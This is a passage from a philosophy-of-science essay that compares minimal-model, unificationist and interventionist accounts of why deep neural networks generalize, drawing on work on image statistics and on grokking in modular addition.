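Robert Batterman's account of explanation centres on that question. He and Collin Rice set it out in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), using a computer model of a fluid in which particles hop between neighbouring points on a grid and bounce off one another according to a few rules. Real fluids look nothing like this, but on a large scale the model flows through a pipe as water does. Batterman and Rice argue that the model explains because physicists can show that a whole class of systems, including the grid and water, behaves alike on a large scale despite differences in small-scale detail. On the usual view, a model explains by resembling its target. Physicists also learn from this demonstration which features do matter, such as local interactions and the conservation of momentum.

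Batterman and Woodward approach generalization in a related way. Their model case is a block made of alternating layers of an insulator and a conductor. If the two materials fill equal volumes and have thermal conductivities of 1 and 9, the block's conductivity is 5 along the layers and 1.8 across them. We can tell which number applies from the arrangement of the layers, at an intermediate scale, but not from the block's atoms or the proportions of its materials. Batterman and Woodward think that a network classifying a photograph of a dog likewise relies on correlations among groups of pixels, at a scale between the single pixel and the whole dog.

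They draw on Daniel Ruderman's work on photographs of woodland, whose statistics look the same at every magnification. Ruderman reproduced this pattern with imaginary cardboard shapes, each painted a random grey and dropped at random so that some cover others. When he converted his photographs to pure black and white, the exponent describing the pattern changed only from 0.19 to 0.20. The cardboard model is much like a minimal model because it shows that the pattern doesn't require trees and streams. Noam Levi and Yaron Oz found similar power laws in the standard image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet.

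A pattern that all these datasets share can't explain why networks do better on digits than on ImageNet. Nor can it explain why networks trained on random labels fail to generalize, because randomizing the labels leaves the images unchanged. To explain these differences, Batterman and Woodward need correlations that differ between classes, and they have some evidence about them. In MNIST, plots of the correlations among three pixels separate sevens from fours better than plots for pairs do. They still need to show that networks generalize alike on all data with certain correlations, whatever else differs, because a minimal model gets its explanatory force from such a demonstration. Training on black-and-white photographs would be a small start. If accuracy fell sharply while the power law stayed the same, the power law would not be sufficient.

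Batterman and Woodward reject the most ambitious kind of unification, a single ranking of hypotheses that suits every domain. They note that networks do worse on tabular data than methods based on decision trees, and attribute this to the lack of smooth, local structure in such data. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this approach a retreat, though Batterman and Woodward leave open whether other kinds of data have smooth, local structure.

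### A broad theory against a well-tested cause

In the 2025 conference paper *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar argue that explaining an oddity such as double descent or grokking for its own sake does little for the field. Researchers have written many papers on these oddities, often with a separate hypothesis for each. Jeffares and van der Schaar see little evidence that many of them occur in real applications, but they think the oddities are worth studying to refine broad theories.

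Varma and colleagues' work on modular addition is a good case for applying this view. Their ungrokking experiment, which removed training examples until networks lost the ability to add, was a clean intervention, but they showed the result only for small transformers trained with weight decay on one kind of arithmetic. By contrast, Wilson's principle in its general form is that networks generalize because something gives them a soft preference for good solutions.

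A unificationist would say that Varma and colleagues have added one fact to a long list, and that twenty such studies would identify twenty causes without explaining why deep networks generalize. On this view, the general principle covers the networks in their study, Wilson's polynomials and image classifiers, and shows that all of them are instances of the same phenomenon.

An interventionist would ask what Varma and colleagues could have predicted from the principle beforehand. Their own account implied a critical training set size that weight decay should not move. The general principle implies neither. It is also compatible with every outcome of the experiments that replaced gradient descent with guessing. If guessed networks do as well, the preference comes from the architecture, and if they do worse, it comes partly from the optimizer. So no intervention could distinguish the principle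 from the rival explanations, because it includes them.

Kitcher would have to side with the interventionist here, because an argument pattern has almost no stringency if it appeals to a preference that can be located anywhere and favour anything. He could add that Varma and colleagues' account is itself a modest unification, since it derives delayed generalization, the critical size and the return to memorizing from one comparison between two circuits.

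The two sides disagree about a broad, stringent theory that nobody has tested by intervention. The unificationist can point to Newton, who derived the motions of planets and tides from one law without manipulating either, and Woodward accepts that this law shows what causes the tides. But astronomers could not run experiments, whereas people who study networks can change the data or the training procedure and train again. For a theory of generalization, breadth is a good reason to run those experiments soon, especially where the theory and a narrower one predict different results.

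They also disagree about whether the narrow result would still be an explanation if a better theory arrived. For Kitcher, only the most unified set of arguments explains anything, so a derivation outside it does not count as an explanation. This seems wrong for Varma and colleagues' result. A more general theory might explain why memorizing circuits need larger weights as the training set grows, and it might correct the account of efficiency, but removing the examples would still have caused those networks to stop adding correctly.
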